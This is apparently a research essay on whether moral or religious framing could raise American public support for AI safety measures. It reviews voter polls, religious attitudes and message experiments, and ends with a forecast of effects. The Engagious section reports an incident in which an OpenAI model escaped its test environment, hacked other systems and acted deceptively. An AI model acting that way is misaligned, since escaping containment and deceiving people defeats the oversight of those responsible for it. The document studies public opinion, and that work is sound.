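Many people who expect a catastrophe from AI do not treat it as a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted for the magazine *The Argument* between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Roughly nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters surveyed, left AI out of their top two.

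Other polls also suggest that AI is a low priority for voters. In a New York Times/Siena poll, fewer than 1% of voters said AI or data centres would matter most to their vote (Scanlon, 2026, *Voters concerned about AI advancement, data center construction, polls show*). Executives' warnings about AI came to dominate the news between the interviews and publication, so the figure may have risen since. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, although AI had risen more than any other issue in the previous year.

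When a survey lets people name only one or two issues, AI has to compete with the cost of living. AI ranks higher when a survey asks about people's own families. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone (2026) found that 38% of parents who were registered voters worried about AI's effect on their children's job prospects, while 26% worried about passing on their religion and 21% about climate change.

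A campaign for AI safety measures would probably gain more by making voters care more about the issue than by increasing support. Legislators can safely ignore a policy that 86% of voters favour if almost none of them will base their vote on it, especially when AI companies are lobbying against it. Moral frames may be better at making people care, since in one of the experiments by Kodapanakkal and colleagues, only the moral message made the issue more important to people.

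### Christians are hopeful and worried

Barna Group, a Christian research company, reported in 2026 that practising Christians are more hopeful about AI than other Americans and just as likely to see it as a threat. Among practising Christians, 62% said AI was making the world a better place, compared with 53% of all adults, and 66% said it was improving their own lives. But 57% also called it a threat, the same share as in the general public. A larger share of pastors, 72%, called AI a threat. According to Christianity Daily, Barna surveyed 1,514 adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors the following month.

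The gap between pastors and their congregations could help or hinder a religious campaign. Worried pastors may be willing to speak about AI, but many of their listeners think it is improving their lives. A sermon could support testing AI without contradicting those listeners' experience, as a sermon condemning the technology would.

By contrast, an earlier American Bible Society survey of 2,506 adults, conducted in January 2024, found practising Christians more sceptical of AI than the public, according to The Christian Post's *Practicing Christians, Scripture engaged more skeptical of AI than general public* (2024). Christians may have become more hopeful as they used AI, but the two organisations asked different questions, so the change may not be real.

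Academic research also links religion to dislike of AI. *God or the Machine* (2026) reports surveys of a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans and of 411 religious Americans. Greater religiosity was associated with more anxiety about AI among the Chileans and more negative attitudes towards it among the Americans. The American survey also examined three possible explanations: morally progressive views, belief that God created people in his image, and discomfort with "playing God". The results suggest that social identity and moral objections to interfering with nature may partly explain the link.

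These findings do not necessarily contradict Barna's. The American survey included only religious people, so it compared more religious believers with less religious ones, whereas Barna compared practising Christians with the whole public. A person can also be anxious about AI and find it useful. Both studies are correlational, and neither tested a message. If belief in God's image makes people wary of AI, a frame about human dignity might strengthen that wariness, or have no effect because those believers had already drawn the conclusion.

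### Other faiths and the non-religious

Much less is known about other religious groups. PRRI's *Darkening Mood and Shifting Political Loyalties Ahead of Midterm Elections* (2026), a large national survey, has no section on AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) provides a rare breakdown by religion. Rasmussen surveyed 1,067 likely voters in April and May 2025 with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. The questions covered concern about AI and a law that would require developers to design AI that protects constitutional rights, such as freedom of speech and religious expression. The margins of error in the table are approximate and assume simple random samples.

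| Group | Number | Very or somewhat concerned | Support the law | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelicals | 189 | 69% | 78% | ±7 points |
| Other Protestants | 211 | 77% | 83% | ±7 points |
| Catholics | 256 | 73% | 79% | ±6 points |
| Jews | 56 | 70% | 80% | ±13 points |
| Muslims | 16 | 74% | 70% | ±24 points |
| Atheists | 90 | 71% | 84% | ±10 points |
| Other | 249 | 68% | 68% | ±6 points |

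Concern was high in every group, and most of the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. The sample included only sixteen Muslims, far too few to describe Muslim opinion. Hindus had no category of their own, and atheists are only part of the non-religious population. The question about the law began with the statement that AI "raises serious concerns", which probably increased support, and the law concerned constitutional rights rather than independent testing. The results suggest that evangelicals and atheists held broadly similar views on AI in 2025, so a religious frame would have little opposition to overcome in either group.

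### Worry about worship is not support for regulation

Surveys of churchgoers often ask about AI's place in religious life, and campaigners could misread the answers as support for regulation. Christianity Daily reports that 61% of the 1,200 Protestant churchgoers Lifeway Research surveyed in September 2025 were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. The figure was 67% among people with evangelical beliefs and 55% among the rest. On whether pastors should use AI to help prepare sermons, 44% were in favour and 43% against.

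The general public is wary too. Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025) reports a Pew survey in which 73% rejected any role for AI in advising people about their faith. But Christianity Daily reports that Barna found 48% of practising Christians would trust AI to help them grow spiritually.

People's views on AI in church may not predict their views on AI safety measures. A churchgoer who dislikes sermons written by AI can ask her pastor to stop using it without any law, and she may oppose a law because she does not want the government involved in her church. Another may happily use a chatbot for Bible study and still want outside experts to test powerful models. A preacher who wants to turn unease about AI in church into support for testing would have to explain the connection, and no survey described here shows how many listeners would accept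 it.

### Republican leaders, Republican voters and state laws

The clearest disagreement between Republican leaders and the public is over preemption, a federal measure that would block states from regulating AI. Toscano and Stone recount that Republican leaders twice failed to insert preemption into bills that Congress had to pass. Trump then signed an executive order telling officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Not all prominent Republicans agree with him. Senator Josh Hawley has said that AI works against "the working man", and Senator Marsha Blackburn has released her own large legislative proposal.

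Toscano and Stone's survey comes from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that has repeatedly warned against preemption, so it is an advocate's poll. They questioned almost 6,200 people, with extra interviews in Michigan and five Republican-leaning states. Nationally, 62% of voters said states should be free to regulate AI, and about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children. Toscano and Stone report strong support for regulation among both Trump and Harris voters.

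They also randomly assigned each person to hear about a Democratic or Republican candidate who took one of three positions on AI, then asked whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters responded well to Republicans who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republican voters were fairly neutral on preemption nationally but more negative in the states with extra interviews, especially Michigan and Louisiana. The random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair, but as Graham and Coppock found, people tend to answer "more or less likely" questions by saying whether they approve. The result is therefore good evidence that voters like liability for harm to children, but not that they would change their vote over it.

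Other advocates' polls have similar results. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters chose mandatory safety and security standards whenever a question offered them, that party differences were negligible, and that preemption was the least popular proposal. Polling organisations with no stake in the outcome, such as Quinnipiac, also find strong support for safety standards, which makes the advocates' results on standards more credible. The independent polls are less useful for checking the advocates' results on preemption.

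Another poll on preemption is harder to interpret because of its wording. In December 2025, Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, told Democratic voters that the bill came mainly from Trump and some Republicans in Congress, then asked whether Democratic leaders should support it. In response, 71% said they should oppose it. The question contained a messenger cue, so some of those voters were probably objecting to Trump. Describing preemption as Trump's policy may rally Democrats but make it harder for Republican voters to oppose it.

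### What religious organisations have asked for

Conservative Christian organisations have mostly supported some oversight of AI. In 2019, the Southern Baptist Convention's public policy arm published an evangelical statement of principles, arguing that because people are made in the image of God, they must not hand moral responsibility to machines. The Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution in 2023 calling on government and industry leaders to develop and regulate AI with great care. Like Pope Leo's encyclical, these texts set out principles compatible with many laws, so a Southern Baptist could cite the resolution to support either mandatory testing or voluntary standards.

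The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 was more political. Its supporters included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, as well as religious leaders. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, polled voters in connection with it. Such a coalition gives people in both parties a familiar name to trust, which could make voters slower to link the issue with one party. It could also put people off, since many Democrats dislike Bannon and many Republicans dislike Rice. A varied list of signatories is not evidence of what their followers think.

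### Does ideology matter less elsewhere?

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries and highest in China, the UK and the US. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive, as were those who knew more about AI. Political ideology and trust in government made no significant difference.

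Participants also chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This preference was weaker in India, and in China it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.072). People on the left and right had similar preferences on all three features.

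This suggests that agreement between left and right on AI regulation extends beyond the United States. But Lundgren and Tallberg estimated the effect of ideology across all seven countries together, and Americans made up only 14% of the sample. A divide among Americans could disappear in that average, especially since "left" and "right" mean different things in China and Brazil. Their general question also covered only whether AI requires regulation, and American parties agree more on that than on how fast AI should be developed.

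The link with perceived risk may be more useful to campaigners. If people support regulation because they think AI is dangerous, a message that changes how dangerous AI seems could affect their support more than one that matches their ideology. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not randomly assign perceptions of risk, and some people may call AI risky because they already want governments to control it.

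## What tests of AI risk messages have found

Researchers have run several randomised experiments on whether making AI seem more dangerous raises support for regulating it. Campaign groups and consultancies have also tested AI messages, mostly by asking people which ones they find compelling or watching small groups react to them.

### Warnings change beliefs more than policy views

A one-sentence warning made little difference to support for developing AI in a 2021 study by Bingaman and colleagues. The warning, which used a "Pandora's box" frame, described AI as bringing many dangers and possibly the end of humanity. Support was 55% among people who read it, 59% among people who read a message framing AI as social progress, and 58% among people who read neither.

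Longer warnings have larger effects. In an experiment in May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, a similar article on its risks, or only a brief definition of AI. Both articles covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. On 7-point scales, the article about risks made people's expectations of AI 0.80 points more negative but raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The article about benefits made expectations 0.40 points more positive and did not significantly change support for regulation.

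The article about risks also raised agreement, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. The reasoning behind independent testing is similar. But the article also slightly lowered people's faith in science to solve problems, which could complicate a campaign that wants the public to trust technical evaluators.

One weakness of these estimates is that the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not apply to the control group. This left 1,330 people in the control group and 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If the groups started out equal in size, more than a third of the people assigned to an article were excluded, and those who remained were probably more patient or more interested in AI than the control group.

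Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar pattern on a narrower subject. They recruited 2,142 Americans through Prolific for a preregistered experiment. Some participants read that AI could greatly reduce buildings' energy use. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. A control group read neither. The table shows the effects on scales from −100 to 100.

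| Outcome | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Belief that AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The negative message changed beliefs about the environment more than five times as much as it changed support for regulation. The 5.4-point gain is also less certain than it looks, because Brodeur and colleagues, who had predicted its direction in advance, used a one-sided test (p = 0.027). The more common two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

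The positive message had a much larger effect on support for subsidies, probably because it was about energy use in buildings and the subsidies were for equipment that reduces it. People may need to see how a policy would address the problem they have just read about. Someone arguing for independent testing of AI could describe a fault that outside evaluators would catch, rather than describe the dangers of AI in general and mention testing at the end.

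Brodeur and colleagues also varied the messenger, attributing the same facts to either a scientific source or a news article. This made almost no difference. But the two versions differed by only a few words, and neither gave readers a person to trust or distrust, so the result is weak evidence about how much influence a pastor or a pope could have.

### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk about everyday harms and avoid talking about extinction. The paper comes from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and its stated aim is to build public pressure for AI regulation.

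In October 2025 the team surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. A question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. A simple version of a message's score is

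score = (share of showings in which people picked it as most compelling) − (share in which they picked it as least compelling)

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Messages about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about existential risk did worst. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

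MaxDiff forces people to choose between messages, so they can't rate everything highly. For the same reason, it can't measure whether a message changes anyone's attitude. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average about zero whether all 18 messages work or none do. Suppose a message about jobs would raise support for an AI testing law by 5 points and a message about extinction would raise it by 4. If people found the jobs message a little more compelling every time they saw the two together, the extinction message would get a poor score despite being nearly as persuasive.

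The survey also had no control group, and it asked people to predict what would make them act. They may simply have picked the subjects they already cared about. Trippenbach and colleagues found a sign of this in their focus groups, where people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The highest-scoring theme could therefore lead to fewer petitions and phone calls than its score suggests.

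Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. The low average for mental health was largely due to one message, in which a speaker described AI as a good therapist that had made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the average rose to zero. A better-written message about extinction might also have improved that theme's position.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result for existential risk with three ideas from psychology: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect responses to AI messages.

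Warnings of extinction had better results in a randomised experiment on 1,200 Americans. Some participants read about existential risk from AI in a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone, and all three versions raised support for AI regulation compared with a control group. The fearful version raised perceived risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. The hopeful version raised support for regulation the most, partly because it made people think that regulation would work. Similarly, the most consistently effective message in the climate megastudy was that collective action had succeeded before.

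This experiment measured the effect of a warning on policy views, so on whether extinction warnings can persuade people, it deserves more weight than the MaxDiff ranking. It did not compare extinction warnings with warnings about jobs or children, so Trippenbach and colleagues could still be right that everyday harms mobilise people better. They hope that anger over, for example, chatbots that harm children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability laws, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that this anger could instead lead only to parental controls and content warnings.

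### Warnings from company leaders and a real incident

People may also rank extinction low because they don't believe it could happen. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research consultancy Engagious, describes an attempt to make catastrophic risk more believable. Engagious held two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

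The first-round script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the risks no longer seemed like implausible scaremongering to them.

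The incident was new information, so it persuaded people more by changing their beliefs than by framing. If the result holds up, an accurate account of a past event may make a warning more persuasive than a change in its moral language would. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy came to a similar view of how *Laudato Si'* won support for climate action.

Engagious also changed an argument about what AI does to people. In the first round, the claim that AI makes people dumber did badly because participants who used AI did not think it had affected them that way. In the second round, the claim that AI is "dehumanizing" scored much better with both sides, and slightly better with liberals than with conservatives. This claim is the part of the script closest to religious teaching about human dignity, but it contained no theology, and participants could have taken "dehumanizing" to mean many things, such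 as losing human contact or a job.

Participants supported the six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives were more receptive to these specific measures than to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

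These findings are useful for writing a message to test, but they are weak evidence that the message works. Engagious does not report the number of participants or name a sponsor. Focus groups are usually small, and people in them influence one another. Engagious also made several changes to the script between rounds, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed to the improvement. It added the incident and the claim about dehumanisation, and it acknowledged that AI risk can sound like science fiction, which may have made sceptical participants more willing to listen.

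An opposing script about the benefits of AI did badly with participants, who did not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. An AI company would probably write a more convincing one, so this result is a poor guide to how a safety campaign would do against organised opposition.

### Fairness, rights and justice

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) comes closest to testing moral frames for AI regulation. FrameWorks is a nonprofit think tank that advises advocacy groups on how to talk about social problems. It wants stronger regulation of AI, mainly because AI can reproduce social biases. The report's three online survey experiments ran from July 2022 to March 2023 and had 7,867 American participants in total.

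The second experiment, with 2,931 people, included one text each about fairness, rights and justice. The fairness text began from the belief that everyone should have what they need to do well, the rights text from fundamental rights, and the justice text from impartial treatment. FrameWorks also discussed human rights and civil rights in focus groups with 36 people, but did not test them as separate frames in the surveys.

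The three texts opened differently but were otherwise very similar. Each blamed companies and others for putting private profit above the public interest, described Black, Brown and low-income communities as especially affected, and called for corporate accountability. The control group read nothing, so any effect could have come from the moral value, the blame, the description of who is especially affected, or just reading about AI.

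The FrameWorks Institute recommends the justice frame and reports that, in the survey experiments, this frame helped people see that biased AI harms communities of colour and low-income communities. But the text they read had just told them this, so their agreement is weak evidence that an appeal to justice persuades.

Support for policy is a better test, and participants rated several measures, including a legal requirement for companies to publish two independent audits of the data they use to train AI. FrameWorks reports no gain in support from the fairness, rights or justice texts. It publishes effect sizes for some of its explanations and metaphors but not for these three texts, so readers can't tell whether the texts had a small effect on policy support or none.

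The experiment could easily have missed a small effect. It compared 12 texts with a control group, so each group had about 225 people if the groups were equal. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Chance could also have produced some of the positive findings. Twelve texts and five sets of questions give 60 comparisons, and about three of those would be statistically significant even if none of the texts had an effect.

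The published effects suggest that assigning blame may matter. FrameWorks Institute tested one text that described AI as echoing society's biases and another that described it as echoing the interests of powerful people. Compared with the control group, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 1.75% higher after the text about society's biases and 6.5% higher after the text about powerful people, but these figures don't measure support for a law.

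### A definition that calms fear of takeover

FrameWorks also advises advocates to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and to add that it isn't aware or conscious in the way humans are. Some people in focus groups and interviews had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over human societies. FrameWorks reports that the definition seemed to reassure them, and that they began to talk about AI as a technology people can control.

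This is an advantage for FrameWorks, which regards takeover as a distraction from bias and other present harms, but a serious drawback for anyone trying to warn the public about losing control of AI. A campaigner who opens a talk with this definition because it sounds neutral could make the rest of the talk less convincing.

The reassurance also rests on a poor argument. An AI system can escape human control without being conscious, because the danger depends on what the system does. The OpenAI model in the Engagious script broke out of its test environment, which is worrying whether or not it was aware of anything.

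A sermon on God's image could unintentionally reassure listeners in the same way. The FrameWorks interviews make this more plausible, though they involved few people and no religious message. A preacher could reduce the risk by adding that a machine with no soul or conscience can still do great harm.

### Does thinking about God change views of AI?

*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) suggests that religion could make people more willing to rely on AI. In eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants, people became more willing to consider AI recommendations and relied less on human ones when researchers brought God to mind. The choices ranged from food and entertainment to mutual funds and dental procedures.

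If this were right, mentioning God in a warning about AI might partly defeat the warning by making listeners more comfortable with the technology, but the finding did not replicate. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments, following the original procedures closely. The entry in FORRT's replication database, *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, lists the attempt as a failure. The effects were not statistically different from zero, and the first four correlations were between 0.00 and 0.03. A correlation of 0.03 means the groups differed by about 0.06 standard deviations, which is too small to matter to a campaigner.

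Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and could not say why the original results did not replicate. Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, suggest that the result might depend on whether participants followed the task instructions and what they already thought of AI. Until a new experiment confirms one of these explanations, the best estimate is that briefly thinking about God has little or no effect on whether people accept advice from AI.

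Long-term religious experience could still affect how people view AI. Zheng et al. (2026) argue in *In God We Trust In AI We Ask* that religion may make people more open to moral advice from AI, because it encourages humility and a habit of seeking wisdom from outside oneself. *God or the Machine* found that more religious people tended to have more negative attitudes towards AI. Both could be true, since someone might ask a chatbot for advice and still dislike AI's effects on society. None of this research measured support for AI safety measures.

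### The missing experiment

A search found no randomised tests of an explicitly moral or religious case for AI safety measures. Kodapanakkal and colleagues tested moral arguments against surveillance and hiring algorithms, but measured opposition to the technology, not support for rules such as independent testing. FrameWorks asked about rules but did not compare its moral texts with a practical argument for the same rules. Even partial evidence on religious arguments is missing, because the experiments on thinking about God contained no argument about AI policy.

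In a fairly simple direct test, researchers would randomly assign people to read a technical, moral or religious argument for the same testing law, with the same facts in each, or to read nothing. Detecting a 3-point difference between any two groups would take about 17,400 people in total if support starts near 50%. Brodeur and colleagues paid participants 75 cents each for their survey. At that rate, payments would total about $13,000 before the recruitment platform's fees. Testing whether the religious argument works better on believers than on other people would take a much larger sample.

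## How far the climate and vaccine findings carry over to AI

Until someone tests a moral or religious case for AI safety measures directly, anyone who expects it to work is arguing by analogy. The argument has three premises:

1. Moral or religious framing changed attitudes to climate change or vaccination.
2. The mechanism behind that change also operates when the subject is AI.
3. Nothing about AI cancels the effect.

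If all three are true, such framing will also change attitudes to AI safety measures. But the climate evidence supports only a small change. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans, after a journal had accepted the study plan. Six of them changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. The messages' effects differed little between the parties, which counts against theories that a message aimed at one group will work much better on that group.

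Moral claims also probably don't make a message more persuasive. *Testing the durability of persuasion from moral appeals about renewable energy* reports an experiment with 4,488 participants that tested animated videos about replacing fossil fuels. Some versions added an explicit moral claim, based on either harm to innocent people or the contamination of nature. Every version was persuasive compared with a control condition, but the versions with explicit moral claims were not clearly more persuasive than those without. So climate research gives campaigners reason to expect that a competent message about AI will move opinion by a few points, but not that a moral message will do better than a good technical one.

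### Which mechanisms could work for AI

An appeal to care should transfer most easily, because concern about harm isn't tied to one subject. Someone who objects to a factory poisoning its neighbours can object to a company releasing a dangerous model for the same reason. Kodapanakkal and colleagues' experiments on surveillance and hiring algorithms support this, although their nonmoral arguments were about as persuasive as the moral ones.

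Stewardship is harder to apply to AI. Genesis 2:15 is about looking after a garden, so a preacher who applies it to software has to explain why the duty covers things people make. Human dignity is a more natural starting point, but the climate and vaccine experiments did not test it, so a campaigner who uses it instead can't assume that the stewardship results still apply.

Adding Christian content to Francis Collins's vaccine message raised trust far more than intentions to vaccinate, and shared faith could work much the same way for AI safety. But Collins could point to broad agreement among medical experts, while AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, an experiment with 2,167 people, a message about the scientific consensus raised estimates of expert agreement by about 20 points. A Christian AI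 researcher has no similar consensus to cite about extinction. This may be a smaller disadvantage than it seems, because *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* found that consensus information changed beliefs about the climate without raising support for policy action or willingness to donate.

### Five differences between the issues

The premise that nothing about AI cancels the effect is harder to defend. The table compares the three issues in the United States.

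| | Climate change | COVID-19 vaccines | AI safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party divide | Wide and long-standing | Wide by 2021 | Small on safety rules, larger on the pace of development |
| Existing support | Divided | High by late 2021, with a firm minority refusing | High for safety standards, much lower for a halt |
| What the message asks for | Personal habits and policies | A personal act | Mostly policies |
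| Familiarity of the harm | Decades of news coverage | Direct experience of the disease | Recent, and partly a prediction |
| Moral or religious counter-arguments | Dominion, divine control | Liberty, purity, trust in God | Fear of a world government, national strength against China |

The small party divide is the best reason to expect framing to work at least as well on AI as on climate. Polls differ on which party has the advantage. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a small Republican lead in trust on AI, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published a week later, gives Democrats a significant advantage. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Only 4% of Democrats approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, compared with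 40% of Republicans, but 42% of Republicans were unsure. This openness could disappear quickly if either party made AI central to its campaigns.

Public support for regulating AI is already high, which leaves framing less room to raise it. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and only 12% wanted less. A message that raised support for a divisive climate policy by 4 points would therefore probably raise support for mandatory AI safety standards by less, though not necessarily support for a halt to development.

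Vaccine campaigns also made a simpler request. A churchgoer could get vaccinated that week, but she can't test an AI model or pass a law. Agreeing with a testing law requires almost nothing of her, so her agreement is easier to win and less valuable. Messages often change beliefs without changing much else. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* randomly assigned climate sceptics to read one of 60 climate articles or a control article. Beliefs about the urgency of climate change rose by 0.23 standard deviations, but an index that gave equal weight to beliefs, policy support, actions and donations rose by only 0.07. If the index is a simple average, the other three outcomes rose by about 0.02 on average.

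An experiment can understate an argument's influence when some participants have already heard it. *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* (Druckman and Leeper, 2012) calls this earlier exposure pretreatment. Suppose, with invented figures, that an argument moves people by 5 points the first time they hear it and has no further effect after that. If 40% of participants already know it, an experiment will find an average effect of only 3 points. Religious arguments for independent testing are probably new to most Americans, so early experiments could find larger effects than recent climate studies did. Those effects might shrink once many churches had made the argument.

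### When opponents answer

Most framing experiments show people one side of a debate, but AI companies and politicians will answer a campaign for safety measures. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested competing frames on urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition changed the influence of frames but did not eliminate it, and the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), they found that competing messages cancelled each other out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the earlier one's influence had faded. A sermon in January may therefore have little effect on a vote in March if companies advertise heavily just before it.

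Competition with China is probably the most serious rival frame on AI. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. The China argument is also moral, since it appeals to loyalty. A campaigner who presents AI testing as protection for the nation will be competing with opponents who claim the same value, and may do better to appeal to care first.

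Warning people about an opposing argument beforehand can reduce its effect. In the experiment on scientific consensus, misinformation that disputed the consensus cancelled the 20-point gain, but an earlier warning about politically motivated misinformation preserved part of the gain. The same approach might help a pastor whose congregation is likely to hear Peter Thiel's claim that AI regulation leads to a world government. She would need to answer the claim without repeating it too often. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) found that repeated exposure made sceptical claims seem truer even to people who accepted climate science. A warning might also work less well against Thiel's claim than it did in the consensus experiment, because his claim is a theological interpretation rather than a factual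 error.

### How quickly persuasion fades

In Coppock's experiments, only a third to a half of an effect remained after ten days, but legislatures take months to pass a law. Global Plant Council's *science coverage of climate change can change minds briefly* describes an experiment in which accurate reporting influenced Republicans and people who had rejected climate change, but its effects on beliefs did not last long.

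Repeating a message can make its effect last longer, but only for a while. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* followed 2,588 people who received either one or three messages about climate change. One week later, 32% of the effect of a single message remained, compared with 83% after three messages. Three messages did not persuade people more strongly than one, however, and after eight weeks the advantage had disappeared, with only 6% to 8% of individuals still persuaded. The study found no backlash, but Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes research in which repeated climate messages tired people who were biased against scientific authority and made them less likely to support climate measures. Weekly sermons on AI could cause the same reaction in listeners who distrust experts.

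In the renewable energy experiment, much of the effect remained when participants were questioned again three weeks later, a better result than in most studies of decay. But the effect lasted about as well when the message left out the explicit moral claims, so the experiment doesn't support the common hope that moral arguments last longer because moral convictions are stable.

### A worked forecast

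A forecast with invented inputs shows how these limits combine. Suppose a religious message raises support for an AI testing law by 4 points among a quarter of the public, has no effect on 60%, and lowers support by 2 points among the remaining 15%. If everyone hears it, the net change is

0.25 × 4 + 0.60 × 0 + 0.15 × (−2) = +0.7 points

The 4-point gain is optimistic, since it is the top of the range that Voelkel and colleagues found. The result is less sensitive to backlash than a campaigner might fear, because support among the 15% would have to fall by more than 6.7 points before the message lowered overall support.

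Fewer than one in three Americans had heard of Pope Francis's climate campaign a month after his encyclical. The table therefore shows what would happen if 30% of the public heard the message, with the same mix of reactions as in the whole population, and its effects then faded at the rates found in the study of repeated messages.

| Situation | Net change in support |
|---|---|
| Everyone hears the message, measured immediately | +0.70 points |
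| 30% hear it, measured immediately | +0.21 points |
| 30% hear it once, measured a week later | +0.07 points |
| 30% hear it three times, measured a week later | +0.17 points |

Even the change in the first row, 0.7 points, is too small for an ordinary experiment to confirm. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 80,000 people per arm when support is near 50%.

Choosing the audience matters more than reaching a large one. If only the quarter of the public that responds well heard the message, support would rise by 1 point, more than if everyone heard it. Nobody can identify that quarter exactly, and other people will hear about a sermon or see it online. Still, these figures suggest that speaking through congregations would work better than buying national advertisements with Bible verses.

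The forecast is different if the outcome is salience, meaning how many voters treat AI as a priority. In Jain's survey, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. If the message raised that share by 2 points among the 30% who hear it, the national figure would rise from 6% to 6.6%, an increase of a tenth. This gain would probably fade too. Direct questions could also easily lead researchers to overestimate it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but someone can prefer such a candidate and still base their vote on prices.

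Calls to legislators may offer the largest return. Suppose a congressional district has 600,000 adults, and one in 1,000 calls about AI safety in a typical month. If the message doubles that rate among the 30% who hear it, the monthly total rises from 600 calls to 780. The member's staff would notice 180 extra calls, but pollsters would not detect a 0.2-point change in support. A call also still counts if the caller later loses interest, because the office has already received it. But opponents can call too, and angry listeners may be the most motivated.

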